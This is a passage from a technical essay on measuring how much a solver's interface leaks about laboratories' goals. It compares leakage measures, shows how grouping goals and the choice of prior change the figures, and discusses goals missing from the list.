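An analyst can also add unlimited detail to goals that aren't quantities. Suppose each laboratory gives its project a code number of k random bits, which has no effect on its questions. If the analyst includes the code number in the secret, each of the eight purposes splits into 2ᵏ equally likely values.

The entropy rises from 3 bits to 3 + k bits, but the mutual information stays the same, as it did for equivalent reward functions. Min-entropy leakage also stays the same. The observer has to guess the code number as well as the purpose, which divides the chance of success by 2ᵏ both before and after the observation, so their ratio doesn't change.

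Interface A, which reveals only the sector, gives these figures:

| Random bits added | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information and min-entropy leakage (bits) | Share of the entropy leaked | Chance of a correct guess before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 512 |
| 17 | 20 | 1 | 5% | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500,000 |
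| 97 | 100 | 1 | 1% | about 1 in 10³⁰ | about 2 in 10³⁰ |

In every row the observer knows for certain whether the membrane is for health or industry. Yet a developer could truthfully describe the last row as leaking 1% of the secret and leaving the observer almost no chance of guessing all of it. Alvim and colleagues similarly note in their axiomatization that putting a thousand zeros in front of a password doesn't necessarily make it more secure. Unlike the zeros, a random code number adds uncertainty, but not about anything the laboratory wants to protect.

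The two figures that stay constant also have a weakness, because the same number of bits can describe either a serious leak or a trivial one. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) consider a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, where the system reveals one randomly chosen user's password. If the observer must guess the whole database, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. If naming any one user's password is enough, the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but the gain in probability is negligible in the first and almost as large as it could be in the second.

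For this reason they also study *additive leakage*, which is the difference between the two chances instead of their ratio. In the table above, additive leakage falls from 12.5 percentage points to almost zero as the random bits accumulate. An analyst who looked only at this figure would see that the observer can't guess the whole secret, but not that the observer has learned the sector. Additive leakage can also mislead because it is the same for a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 as for one from 0.4 to 0.7, although Alvim and colleagues point out that the first is far more significant. An analyst can avoid most of these problems by removing irrelevant detail from the secret and then reporting both chances, so that readers can work out the ratio and the difference.

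### How merging can raise min-entropy leakage

Merging goals removes detail and can increase min-entropy leakage. Suppose there is a 0.30 probability that a laboratory wants a dialysis membrane, and a 0.07 probability that it has each of ten industrial purposes instead. Its query reveals only whether it wants a dialysis membrane.

With the full list of eleven goals, the observer's best guess beforehand is dialysis, which is right with probability 0.30. Afterwards, the observer identifies dialysis whenever it is the goal, and otherwise has to guess among the ten industrial purposes. The probability of a right guess is now 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(0.37/0.30), or about 0.30 bits.

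Suppose the analyst merges the ten industrial purposes into one. The best guess beforehand is "industry", which is right with probability 0.70, and afterwards the observer is always right, so the leakage is log₂(1/0.70), or about 0.51 bits. The mutual information is about 0.88 bits whether or not the goals are merged, because the ten industrial goals have identical rows, which makes the conditional term in the chain rule zero.

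Partial merging gives still higher figures:

| Treatment of the ten industrial purposes | Chance before | Chance after | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Additive leakage | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate goals | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Five pairs | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Two groups of five | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| One group of ten | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

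The leakage almost triples and then falls by more than a third, although the laboratory and its query stay the same. Merging goals makes the right one easier to guess both before and after the query. In the second and third rows, it helps mostly after the query, when the observer has ruled out dialysis and is choosing among the industrial groups. In the last row, "industry" is already a good guess without the query, so the query improves the observer's chance of guessing correctly by a smaller factor.

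Espinoza and Smith (2012) prove the general result behind this in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade*. They study two channels in sequence, where the output of the first is the input of the second. They don't discuss goals, but their result applies to merged ones. The first channel starts from a group and picks a goal within it at random, and the second turns that goal into a query. Espinoza and Smith show that the min-entropy leakage of the whole sequence cannot exceed that of the first channel but can exceed that of the second. The second channel alone is the analysis with the full list of goals, so the figure for merged goals can be higher than the figure for the full list. The mutual information of the sequence cannot exceed that of either channel. They show that the same is true of min-entropy leakage if one compares the largest leakage over all priors instead of the leakage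 for one prior.

The figures differ because they measure leakage for different guessing tasks, so the difference is not a defect in min-entropy leakage. Merging goals has the same effect as keeping the full list and letting the observer succeed by naming the right group. Researchers express such rules with a *gain function*, which assigns a score to each combination of a guess and a true value, and call the resulting measure *g-leakage*. *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow* (Bordenabe and Smith, 2016) proves a more general equivalence between min-entropy leakage about any variable correlated with the secret and g-leakage about the secret itself. A merged goal is a simple case of a correlated variable. So 0.30 bits is the correct figure for an observer who needs the exact purpose, and 0.51 bits is correct for one who only needs to know whether it is dialysis or industry.

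### Two interfaces that change places

A developer may care less about the size of a leak than about which of two designs leaks less. But this comparison also depends on the grouping, as interface A (sector) and interface B (results and scale) show. Mutual information and min-entropy leakage agree on every figure in this table:

| Secret | Leakage through A (bits) | Leakage through B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
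| The full purpose | 1 | 2 |
| The sector | 1 | 0 |
| Public or commercial results | 0 | 1 |
| Results and scale together | 0 | 2 |

B leaks more than A about the full purpose but less about the sector. The ranking reverses because, by the chain rule, all of B's 2 bits are in the conditional term, which disappears when the analyst merges the purposes by sector. In *MosaicLeaks*, the ranking of two AI agents similarly reversed when the definition of a leak changed.

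The laboratory should therefore use A to hide plans for mass production from a supplier and B to hide its sector from a rival, even though B reveals more about the laboratory's purpose overall.

Some rankings hold however the goals are grouped. A cannot leak more about anything than an interface that shows both the sector and the plans for results, because anyone who sees that interface's output can reproduce A's by ignoring the results. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) sets out the underlying theorem, which is due to the statistician David Blackwell. One channel is at least as useful as another for every decision and every prior if and only if the second channel's output can be produced by processing the first's, possibly with added randomness. Alvim and colleagues describe the matching result for g-leakage. Since merging goals is equivalent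 to choosing a gain function, no regrouping can reverse a ranking of this kind.

Before comparing two interfaces in bits, a developer should check whether one's output can be computed from the other's. If so, the choice of goal space can't change which leaks more, although it may produce a tie. A and B fail this test, because nobody can work out the sector from the plans for results and scale, or the plans from the sector.

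### The channel for a merged goal

An analyst who merges goals also needs a new channel, with one row for each group. If z is a group, its probability is the sum of π(x) over the goals in it, and a goal x in the group has conditional probability π(x | z) = π(x) / π(z). The probability of query y from someone in group z is then the average of the old rows, weighted by how common each goal is within the group:

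D(z, y) = Σ_{x in z} π(x | z) C(x, y)

Unlike C, D depends on how many people have each goal, so it describes a population as well as a system.

Suppose half of all laboratories work in health and half in industry. Some health laboratories want a membrane for dialysis, and 80% of their queries are about blood. Other health laboratories want a membrane for filtering drugs, and 20% of their queries are about blood. For industrial laboratories, the share is 10%. The observer sees whether a query is about blood. The analyst merges the two health goals.

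| Dialysis and drug filtering as shares of health laboratories | Chance that a health laboratory asks about blood | Mutual information about the sector (bits) | Min-entropy leakage about the sector (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The mutual information more than doubles, although the interface, the split between health and industry, and the questions asked by laboratories with any given goal all stay the same. A developer who measured the merged channel among one group of customers could therefore be badly wrong about another group. With the full list of goals, the developer could keep the rows for dialysis and drug filtering and change only the prior.

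The population doesn't matter if all the goals in a group have identical rows, since every weighted average of them is the same. This is another advantage of using the finest division that the queries can separate. But even a detailed list probably consists of merged goals. "Dialysis" covers laboratories with very different budgets, and if they ask different questions, the row for dialysis is an average over some population. A longer list makes the channel less dependent on the population but is unlikely to remove the dependence completely.

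Merging is also easier than splitting. To merge two goals, the analyst needs only their rows and probabilities. To split a group, the analyst needs new data, because many combinations of rows have the same average. In the first row of the table, health laboratories ask about blood half of the time. That average would be the same if each kind of health laboratory asked about blood half of the time, but then the query would reveal nothing about which health goal a laboratory had.

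An analyst who lacks such data might give every goal in a group the group's average row. Rauh and colleagues show that this shortcut always lowers the mutual information or leaves it unchanged, but can still make the queries look more useful to an observer than they are. The numbers in their example fit three kinds of laboratory:

| Goal | Probability | True chance of a question about chemistry | Chance after averaging the two medical goals |
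|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a medical design | 3/8 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sell a medical membrane | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sell an industrial membrane | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

All other questions are about manufacturing. A rival company can prepare either a medical or an industrial product. It gains 1 unit if the laboratory is about to sell in the market it prepared for, and nothing if the laboratory only publishes.

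Without seeing a query, the rival does best to prepare a medical product, for an expected gain of 3/8. Seeing a query through the true channel doesn't raise this gain, because a medical product is still the better choice after a question about chemistry, and the two products are equally good after one about manufacturing. With the averaged rows, however, an industrial product looks better after a question about manufacturing, and the expected gain appears to be 1/2. Merging therefore makes worthless queries look valuable to this rival, even though it lowers the mutual information from about 0.66 bits to 0.31. A merged channel is suitable only for questions about the groups, such as whether the laboratory works in health, and not for harms that depend on differences within them.

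### Which figures survive which change

*Maximal leakage* is the largest factor, in bits, by which an observation can increase the chance of correctly guessing, in one try, any attribute that affects the observation only through the input. *An Operational Approach* (2018) requires a leakage measure to obey the data-processing inequality on both sides, so that processing either the secret or the observation cannot raise the figure. Merging goals processes the secret, so it cannot raise maximal leakage, although it can raise min-entropy leakage.

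The table assumes that the true probabilities stay fixed, that every goal has some chance of being the true one, and that the query leaks something to begin with.

| Figure | Adding random detail that doesn't affect the query | Merging goals with identical rows | Merging goals with different rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the goal | Rises by the number of bits added | Falls | Falls |
| Mutual information | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |
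| Share of the entropy leaked | Falls towards zero | Rises | Can rise or fall |
| Min-entropy leakage | Stays the same | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Additive leakage | Halves with each bit added | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Which of two interfaces has the higher mutual information | Stays the same | Stays the same, if the rows are identical under both interfaces | Can change, unless one interface's output can be computed from the other's |
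| Maximal leakage | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls or stays the same |

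## Where the probabilities over goals come from

The examples so far have mostly taken the probabilities of the laboratory's goals as given. In practice someone has to supply them, and switching from one source to another can change a leakage figure as much as regrouping the goals does.

### Three priors behind one symbol

When the secret is a laboratory's goal, the symbol π can stand for any of these:

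- how often each goal occurs among the laboratories that use the solver
- what the solver believes about the goal of the laboratory it is serving
- what a well-informed observer would believe, such as someone who knows the industry and has read the laboratory's press releases

All three priors can be the same for a randomly generated password, because everyone can know the rule that generated it, but they will usually differ for a goal. Suppose half of all laboratories work in health, but the solver puts the probability of health at 80%. An observer who knows that this laboratory belongs to a hospital puts it at 98%. Interface A reveals the sector exactly, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the sector under each prior.

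| Source of the prior | Probability of health | Mutual information through interface A (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among laboratories | 50% | 1 |
| The solver's belief | 80% | 0.72 |
| The informed observer's belief | 98% | 0.14 |

In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005) complain that older measures of leakage concern "some unspecified agent's uncertainty rather than an attacker's".

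The 80% in the table applies only if the solver has a belief about sectors, and a solver with no concept of people may not have one. It may represent the fact that the membrane will touch blood, because this rules out some materials, without representing anyone who wants something. In that case, it would assign no probability at all to "the laboratory hopes to sell to hospitals".

The analyst also can't set the missing probabilities to zero. Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) points out that probabilities over a complete list must sum to 1, so they can't all be zero, and that Bayes' rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero. Giving every goal an equal probability would assume the solver has a list of human goals, which its developers tried to leave out.

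The developers may therefore have to use someone else's probabilities. A figure based on the informed observer's belief measures how much that observer, perhaps an engineer reading the logs, would learn about the goal from the queries. It doesn't show that the solver has learned anything, but by the data-processing inequality it is an upper limit on the mutual information between the goal and anything the solver computes from the queries.

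However, the figure may be low only because the observer already knew the answer. The interface is as revealing in the last row of the table as in the first. The frequencies are probably the better choice for the solver's developers. Kumar and Garrabrant want little mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences. Mutual information depends on how the two vary together across many users, so an analyst can calculate it without attributing beliefs to the system.

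### When the observer is wrong

Calculating mutual information from an observer's belief assumes that the belief is correct. Clarkson and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. An attacker knows that a password is A, B or C. An informant has said it is A, so the attacker gives A a probability of 98% and the others 1% each. The password is really C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now gives B and C 50% each. The attacker's entropy has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on uncertainty shows no leak, although the attacker is much closer to the truth.

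Clarkson and colleagues measure accuracy instead. If b(x) is the probability that the observer gave to the true value x before the observation, and b′(x) is the probability afterwards, the information gained is

log₂ [ b′(x) / b(x) ]

The attacker's probability for C rose from 1% to 50%, a gain of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. This is more than the 2 bits it takes to store one of three passwords, because correcting a confident mistake takes more information than learning something one had no belief about. If the informant had been right, the attacker would have gained only 0.03 bits from the same attempt.

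The information gain can also be negative. Suppose a laboratory wants a dialysis membrane, and an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that this is its goal. The laboratory happens to ask about industrial solvents, and the observer lowers the probability to 0.5%. The observer has lost 1 bit of information, which Clarkson and colleagues call misinformation.

They also prove that successive gains add up. If the attacker tries B next, the second failure leaves only C, and the attacker gains 1 more bit. The total is 6.6 bits, the same as the formula gives for going straight from 1% to 100%. An analyst could therefore keep a running total for a laboratory that sends hundreds of queries.

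If the observer's prior matches the true frequencies and the observer knows the channel, the average gain equals the mutual information. If the prior is wrong but the observer still knows the channel, the average gain is never lower than the mutual information and is usually higher, because the observer also has a wrong prior to correct. In the example with interface A, suppose half of the laboratories work in health but the solver starts with an 80% probability of health. It would gain 0.32 bits from each health laboratory and 2.32 bits from each industrial one, for an average of 1.32 bits.

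A wrong idea of the channel is worse. Suppose an observer with the right prior is 90% sure of the sector after every query, but the queries are unrelated to the sector. The observer's probability for the true sector rises from 50% to 90% half of the time and falls to 10% the other half, for an average loss of about 0.74 bits. The solver's developers might welcome this loss, but it depends on the solver's model of its users staying wrong.

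*Quantifying leakage in the presence of unreliable sources of information* (2017) proposes a leakage measure, based on min-entropy, that accounts for the beliefs of an observer who makes a single guess. It is meant for attackers who pick up misleading or outdated facts about people online.

### Leakage from a single query

The accuracy formula requires the analyst to know the true goal, which is possible in an experiment but usually not in real use. A monitor that warned a laboratory after each revealing query, for example, would have to work without knowing the goal. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) offers a measure for this purpose.

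The obvious way to measure leakage is to subtract the entropy after the query from the entropy before it. The numbers in one example are consistent with three possible goals. The observer gives desalination a probability of 7/8, and dialysis and drug filtering 1/16 each. A question about blood rules out desalination and leaves the other two equally likely. The entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the method gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, even though the observer has ruled out the most likely goal.

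Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using one set of probabilities for two purposes. The prior describes what the observer believed, but it is also the standard for judging that belief, even after the query has shown it to be a poor one. They instead judge both the old and new beliefs against the best information available, which here is the new belief. The old belief gave each of the two remaining goals a probability of 1/16, for a score of log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty. The new belief gives each a probability of 1/2, for a score of 1 bit. The leakage is therefore 3 bits.

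Clarkson and colleagues' formula also gives 3 bits here, whichever of the two remaining goals is the true one. An analyst can calculate the newer measure without knowing the true goal. It also works for other kinds of observer, such as one who makes a single guess. Its average over everything the observer might see equals the standard figure for the whole system, so an analyst can use both without contradiction.

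The weakness of Soares and colleagues' measure is that the analyst has to know which belief is better informed. They acknowledge that the probabilities alone don't show this, and that the measured leakage is never negative, whichever belief is the baseline. If the observer has updated by Bayes' rule with the right channel, the later belief is better informed on average, but it can still be further from the truth in a particular case. Clarkson and colleagues consider a program that reports a secret bit correctly 99% of the time. After a false report, an observer who began at 50% assigns the truth a probability of only 1%. Clarkson and colleagues' formula counts this as a loss of 5.6 bits, while Soares and colleagues' measure, with the observer's new belief as the baseline, counts it as a leak of 0.92 bits.

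For human goals, the right channel depends on a model of behaviour, which may be wrong. A monitor with a poor model could report a steady leak while its estimate of the goal got worse.

### Equal probabilities

An analyst who doesn't know how common each goal is may give every goal on the list the same probability. The measured leakage then depends on how the list divides up the goals. Suppose the goals are A and B, and a query reveals only whether the person's goal is A. With equal probabilities, the query leaks 1 bit. If the analyst instead splits B into nine separate goals, A gets a probability of 1/10 and the same query leaks 0.47 bits.

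| Number of goals listed in place of B | Probability of A | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage about whether A holds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Splitting goals never lowers the mutual information if their total probability stays fixed. Here it falls because each new entry on the list takes probability away from A. (If the observer has to name the exact goal, the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit in every row, because the query doubles the chance of success however long the list is.)

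The same problem arises when the goal is a quantity rather than an item on a list. Suppose the analyst knows only that the most a laboratory will pay for a membrane is between €1 and €10, and a query reveals whether this limit is above €2. If every price in the range is equally likely, the chance that the limit is €2 or less is 1/9, and the query leaks 0.50 bits. But the analyst could also describe the limit as a number of membranes per euro, between 0.1 and 1. If every number in that range is equally likely, the chance that the limit is €2 or less is 5/9, and the query leaks 0.99 bits.

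Philosophers have long known this problem as a paradox of the *principle of indifference*, which says to give equal belief to outcomes when there is no reason to favour any. Norton repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. If we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, the principle gives France a probability of 1/3, but grouping Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles raises it to 1/2.

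Norton finds it far-fetched that some property of one list would justify giving equal probabilities to the items on that list alone, and adds that people could be too ignorant to know which list has the property. He also gives a case in which neither of two descriptions has any advantage. A glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is too. The chance that there is more water than wine is 2/3 if all ratios of water to wine are equally likely, but 1/3 if all ratios of wine to water are equally likely.

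Norton attributes the problem to representing complete ignorance as a probability distribution, not to the principle of indifference. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in "France", "Ireland" and "the British Isles", even though the British Isles include Ireland. Probabilities can't work this way because the probability of a region must equal the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Assigning equal probabilities therefore expresses some knowledge about the right way to divide the possibilities.

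If Norton is right, an analyst who knows nothing about people's goals has no prior to put into the leakage formulas. Norton mentions a practical answer from two statisticians, who suggest using scientific judgement to choose a suitable level of detail. That is reasonable, but equal probabilities then rest on that judgement, not on ignorance. Grouping goals by the harm a leak would do works well for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't justify equal probabilities either. There is no reason to expect goals whose leak would help a rival to be as common as goals whose leak wouldn't.

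### Asking people for estimates

The analyst could instead ask experts how likely each goal is. But people's estimates tend to be biased towards equal probabilities for whatever items are listed. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. Fox and Clemen demonstrated it in five studies in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe several of these studies in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research Volume III* (2005).

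In one study, members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom study or practise this kind of estimation, assigned probabilities to five ranges for the society's membership in five years. Half of them saw one range above 1,000, and the others saw four. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. An observation that revealed whether membership would exceed 1,000 would leak 0.53 bits under the first estimate and 0.84 bits under the second.

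In another study, business students estimated the probabilities of where two stock indexes would finish the year. They knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, with a median self-rating of 0 out of 10. The median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when this was one of four ranges, and 75% when it was split into three of the four. Dividing the probability equally among the ranges gives the same values. For the NASDAQ, where the median self-rating was 7, the corresponding medians were 25% and 50%.

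*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of a person's evidence and a prior that gives every item an equal share, and aims to reduce the bias. A simple version puts a weight w on the prior and 1 − w on the evidence. We can roughly estimate w by comparing the medians under the two lists, if we treat each pair of medians as one person's.

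| Judgement | Equal shares under the two lists | Median estimates | Implied weight on the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on the Jakarta index | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 100% |
| Students on the NASDAQ | 25% and 75% | 25% and 50% | 50% |
| Decision analysts on their society | 20% and 80% | 12% and 27% | 25% |

By this calculation, the decision analysts' own evidence implied a probability of about 9%, below both groups' medians. Membrane experts may know less about laboratories' purposes than the decision analysts knew about their own society, so their estimates could depend even more on the list.

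The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the week's hottest day would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but the median answers were 30% and 15%. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of these experiments with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the estimation tasks, though it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for it when people chose between bets.

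*Partition Priming in Judgments of Imprecise Probabilities* found the same dependence in people's lower and upper limits, so asking for a range of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Putting examples inside a single item is safer than listing them separately. Fox and Clemen asked which business school would be ranked top next. Describing "a school other than Wharton" as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school" didn't raise its probability, but listing each school separately did. An analyst can also show different lists to two groups of experts, as Fox and Clemen did. If the answers disagree, the analyst at least knows how much the leakage figure depends on the list.

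### Favouring goals with short descriptions

Another approach, which goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, gives more probability to goals with shorter descriptions. The analyst writes each goal in a code of zeros and ones, and a goal whose code is L(x) bits long gets a probability proportional to

2^(−L(x))

This avoids the problem with longer lists if the analyst splits goals by extending their codes. Suppose "dialysis" has the code 0, so its probability is 1/2. If the analyst divides it into dialysis at home (00) and dialysis in hospital (01), each gets 1/4 and the total is still 1/2.

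But the probabilities now depend on the choice of language, as they did before on the choice of list. "Dialysis" might take 1 bit in a language for medical engineers, while describing a membrane that cleans blood might take 7 bits in a language for oil refiners. A query that reveals whether the laboratory wants a dialysis membrane leaks 1 bit in the first language, but only about 0.07 bits in the second, where dialysis has a probability of 1/128.

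A well-known theorem limits this effect for general-purpose programming languages. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This limit is too loose to help much with a list of human goals, since even a 20-bit translator would allow a goal's probability to change by a factor of about a million.

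It is also unclear why people should want what is easy to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that absurd explanations of a person's behaviour can have some of the shortest descriptions. Measuring description length in ordinary vocabulary may work better, since people tend to have short words for things they often talk about. But the prior is then an indirect estimate of how common each goal is, and the analyst might do better to count how often people pursue each one.

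### Counting goals in usage logs

Published shares of chatbot use give a prior based on real behaviour, but the logs record only queries, so a researcher or a classifier has to infer each user's goal. If the analyst then uses the same data to estimate the channel, and every inferred goal is a function of the query, the estimated leakage will be 100% of the secret, however little one could learn about users' actual goals from their queries. To avoid this, the analyst needs to learn some users' goals in another way, for example by asking them.

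The analyst also has to decide whether to count queries or laboratories. Suppose nine health laboratories send ten queries a month each, and one industrial laboratory sends 90. Industry accounts for half of the queries but only a tenth of the laboratories. If each query reveals the sector, it leaks 1 bit when the analyst counts queries and 0.47 bits when the analyst counts laboratories. Counting queries suits an observer who picks an anonymous query from the log, while counting laboratories suits one who wants to know what a particular laboratory is doing.

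Logs also leave out people who never used the service, perhaps because they had something to hide. Leakage may matter most for these people's goals. A prior taken from a general chatbot may also poorly describe the goals of people who use a solver that only designs membranes.

### Asking a language model

A language model can produce a probability for any goal in seconds. This is probably a rough substitute for the informed observer's estimate, since the model was trained on a great deal of text about laboratories but has no systematic count of their goals. The analyst can ask the model to state a number or can read off the probability it assigns to each possible next word. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these two methods can give different results.

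It also found that the labels and positions of the options affect the probabilities a model gives. The researchers told several models that a set of outcomes were equally likely and measured the probability of the outcome labelled "A". Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, a model from late 2024, gave it 81% with two outcomes, 45% with four and 41% with six, while the correct figures are 50%, 25% and 17%. If an analyst used the 81% as the prior for one of two equally common goals, a query that revealed the goal would seem to leak 0.70 bits instead of 1. Newer models may do better, and an analyst can reduce this bias by shuffling the options and averaging the answers.

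Shuffling doesn't help with a bias towards common words. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied what language models predict when they have few clues. In all four model families, ranging from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters, the models relied on how often each word occurred in their training text. They relied on this less as the context became more informative, and larger models and reasoning models generally relied on it less too.

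Asking about a laboratory's purpose without giving other details leaves a model with very few clues. Its probability for "dialysis" may therefore partly reflect how often people write the word, and people may write more about dialysis than about removing salt from process water, regardless of which project is more common. Liu and colleagues' results suggest giving the model as much context as possible, such as the country, the field and the size of the laboratory. But each added detail moves the answer from the goal's frequency among all laboratories towards what someone who knows this laboratory would believe.

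### Laboratories with habits

Even a prior with the right frequencies can hide how individual users choose their secrets. In their work on how people generate secrets, Alvim and colleagues consider two populations of users who choose between two secrets, x₁ and x₂. In one population, half of the users always choose x₁ and half always choose x₂. In the other, every user chooses at random each time. The averaged prior is 1/2 for each secret in both populations, so an observer who knows only this prior guesses correctly half the time.

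If the observer learns which kind of user is choosing, they can guess the secret with certainty in the first population, but the chance of a correct guess is still 1/2 in the second. Alvim and colleagues call the first population's protection *security by aggregation*, which lasts only as long as the observer can't tell users apart. The second has *security by strategy*, which comes from unpredictability in each user's choices.

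They propose replacing the single prior with a distribution over strategies, where each strategy is a set of probabilities for the secret. The observer's chance of guessing correctly from the averaged prior is then the chance for an observer who knows the strategy, multiplied by the fraction of that chance that remains when the observer doesn't know it. This product is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for the users with fixed choices and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for those who choose at random.

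Whether knowing the strategy helps also depends on what the observer wants. Suppose half of the laboratories always work in health, and the other half work in health on 90% of their projects and in industry on the rest. An observer who only wants to name the sector correctly should always guess "health" and will be right 95% of the time, with or without knowing which kind of laboratory it is. But a rival who values correctly identifying an industrial project 9.5 times as much as a health project gains slightly from knowing, because it should guess "industry" for the less consistent laboratories.

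Real observers' knowledge usually falls between the two extremes. In another example from Alvim and colleagues, six users with different habits live in three regions. Their figures give the following chances of guessing the secret before the system reveals anything. The last column shows the min-entropy leakage if the system then reveals the secret completely.

| What the observer knows | Chance of guessing correctly beforehand | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
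|---|---|---|
| Only the averaged prior | 54% | 0.88 |
| The user's region | 61% | 0.72 |
| The user's identity | 74% | 0.43 |

All three observers end up knowing the secret, but the reported leakage is lowest for the one who knew most at the start. The same would happen if laboratories used the solver from named accounts. An observer may learn more about a laboratory's goal from its account name than from its next query, and an analyst who builds that knowledge into the prior will not count it as leakage. This is another reason to report the chance of a correct guess before and after the query, as well as the leakage in bits.

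## Goals missing from the list

Good probabilities for the listed goals don't help if the true goal isn't on the list. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior over the listed goals sums to 1 whatever the observer sees, so evidence of a missing goal counts in favour of whichever listed goal fits it best, however poorly. The leakage figure then describes a confident but false inference.

### Evidence for the wrong goal

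Suppose an observer thinks a laboratory wants its membrane for drug filtering, dialysis or desalination, each with probability 1/3. In fact the laboratory wants to take the alcohol out of beer, and it asks which membranes let ethanol through. Drug makers use ethanol as a solvent, so perhaps 2% of their questions are of this kind, compared with 0.1% for each of the other two goals. The posterior probability of drug filtering is

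2 / (2 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

The entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 0.53, so an analyst with the same list would report that the question leaked about 1.05 bits. Clarkson and colleagues' accuracy formula detects confident mistakes among listed goals, but it is undefined here because the true goal had probability zero both before and after the question, which gives log₂(0/0).

Averaged over the three goals, the chance of such a question was only 0.7%. This is a warning that none of them explains the question well, but Bayes' rule divides by this average, so the warning doesn't appear in the result. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the same fault in robots that learn from people. The robots treat a person's input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them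 is.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot to make it keep its distance from her. The robot has no concept of distance from people, so it changes its estimate of some other preference. The paper proposes that a robot should learn less from a correction that would be a poor way of achieving any objective it knows about, and a user study found that this reduced unintended learning. An analyst could check queries in a similar way, but almost any exact question is improbable under every goal, so a low probability is suspicious only when compared with other questions of the same kind.

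Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, measured how confident an observer becomes when the true goal is missing from the list. A simulated robot drove around an obstacle to one of two places. Anschel and Keren gave four inference methods a list that omitted the robot's real destination but included the other one and two more that were nowhere near its path. The last column of the table converts the methods' entropies into apparent information, assuming each method began with equal probabilities for the listed goals.

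| Method | Average confidence in its top candidate | Runs with at least 90% confidence | Apparent information gained (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoRD, their own method | 80% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Particle filter | 82% | 38% | 0.94 |
| Naive baseline | 98% | 95% | 1.53 |
| OWR, which runs one filter for each goal | 100% | 100% | 1.58 |

OWR assigned full probability to a wrong destination in all 200 runs, which by this calculation is the maximum information gain for a list of three. WoRD came close to certainty much less often, but its confidence still averaged 80%.

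Adding goals to the list as a precaution can also reduce accuracy. When Anschel and Keren kept the true destination and added six irrelevant ones, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%.

A single unrelated act can also mislead an observer whose list of goals is complete. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), an existing program correctly recognised that someone was cooking spaghetti carbonara. After the researchers inserted one stray action, adding milk to a second pot, the program concluded that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. A chemist who asks the solver one idle question could mislead an observer in the same way.

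### Any word in the dictionary

People often guess a stranger's goal without a list of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied how they do this using scenes in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Earlier studies of this task gave the observer 5 to 20 possible words. In this study, the word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell.

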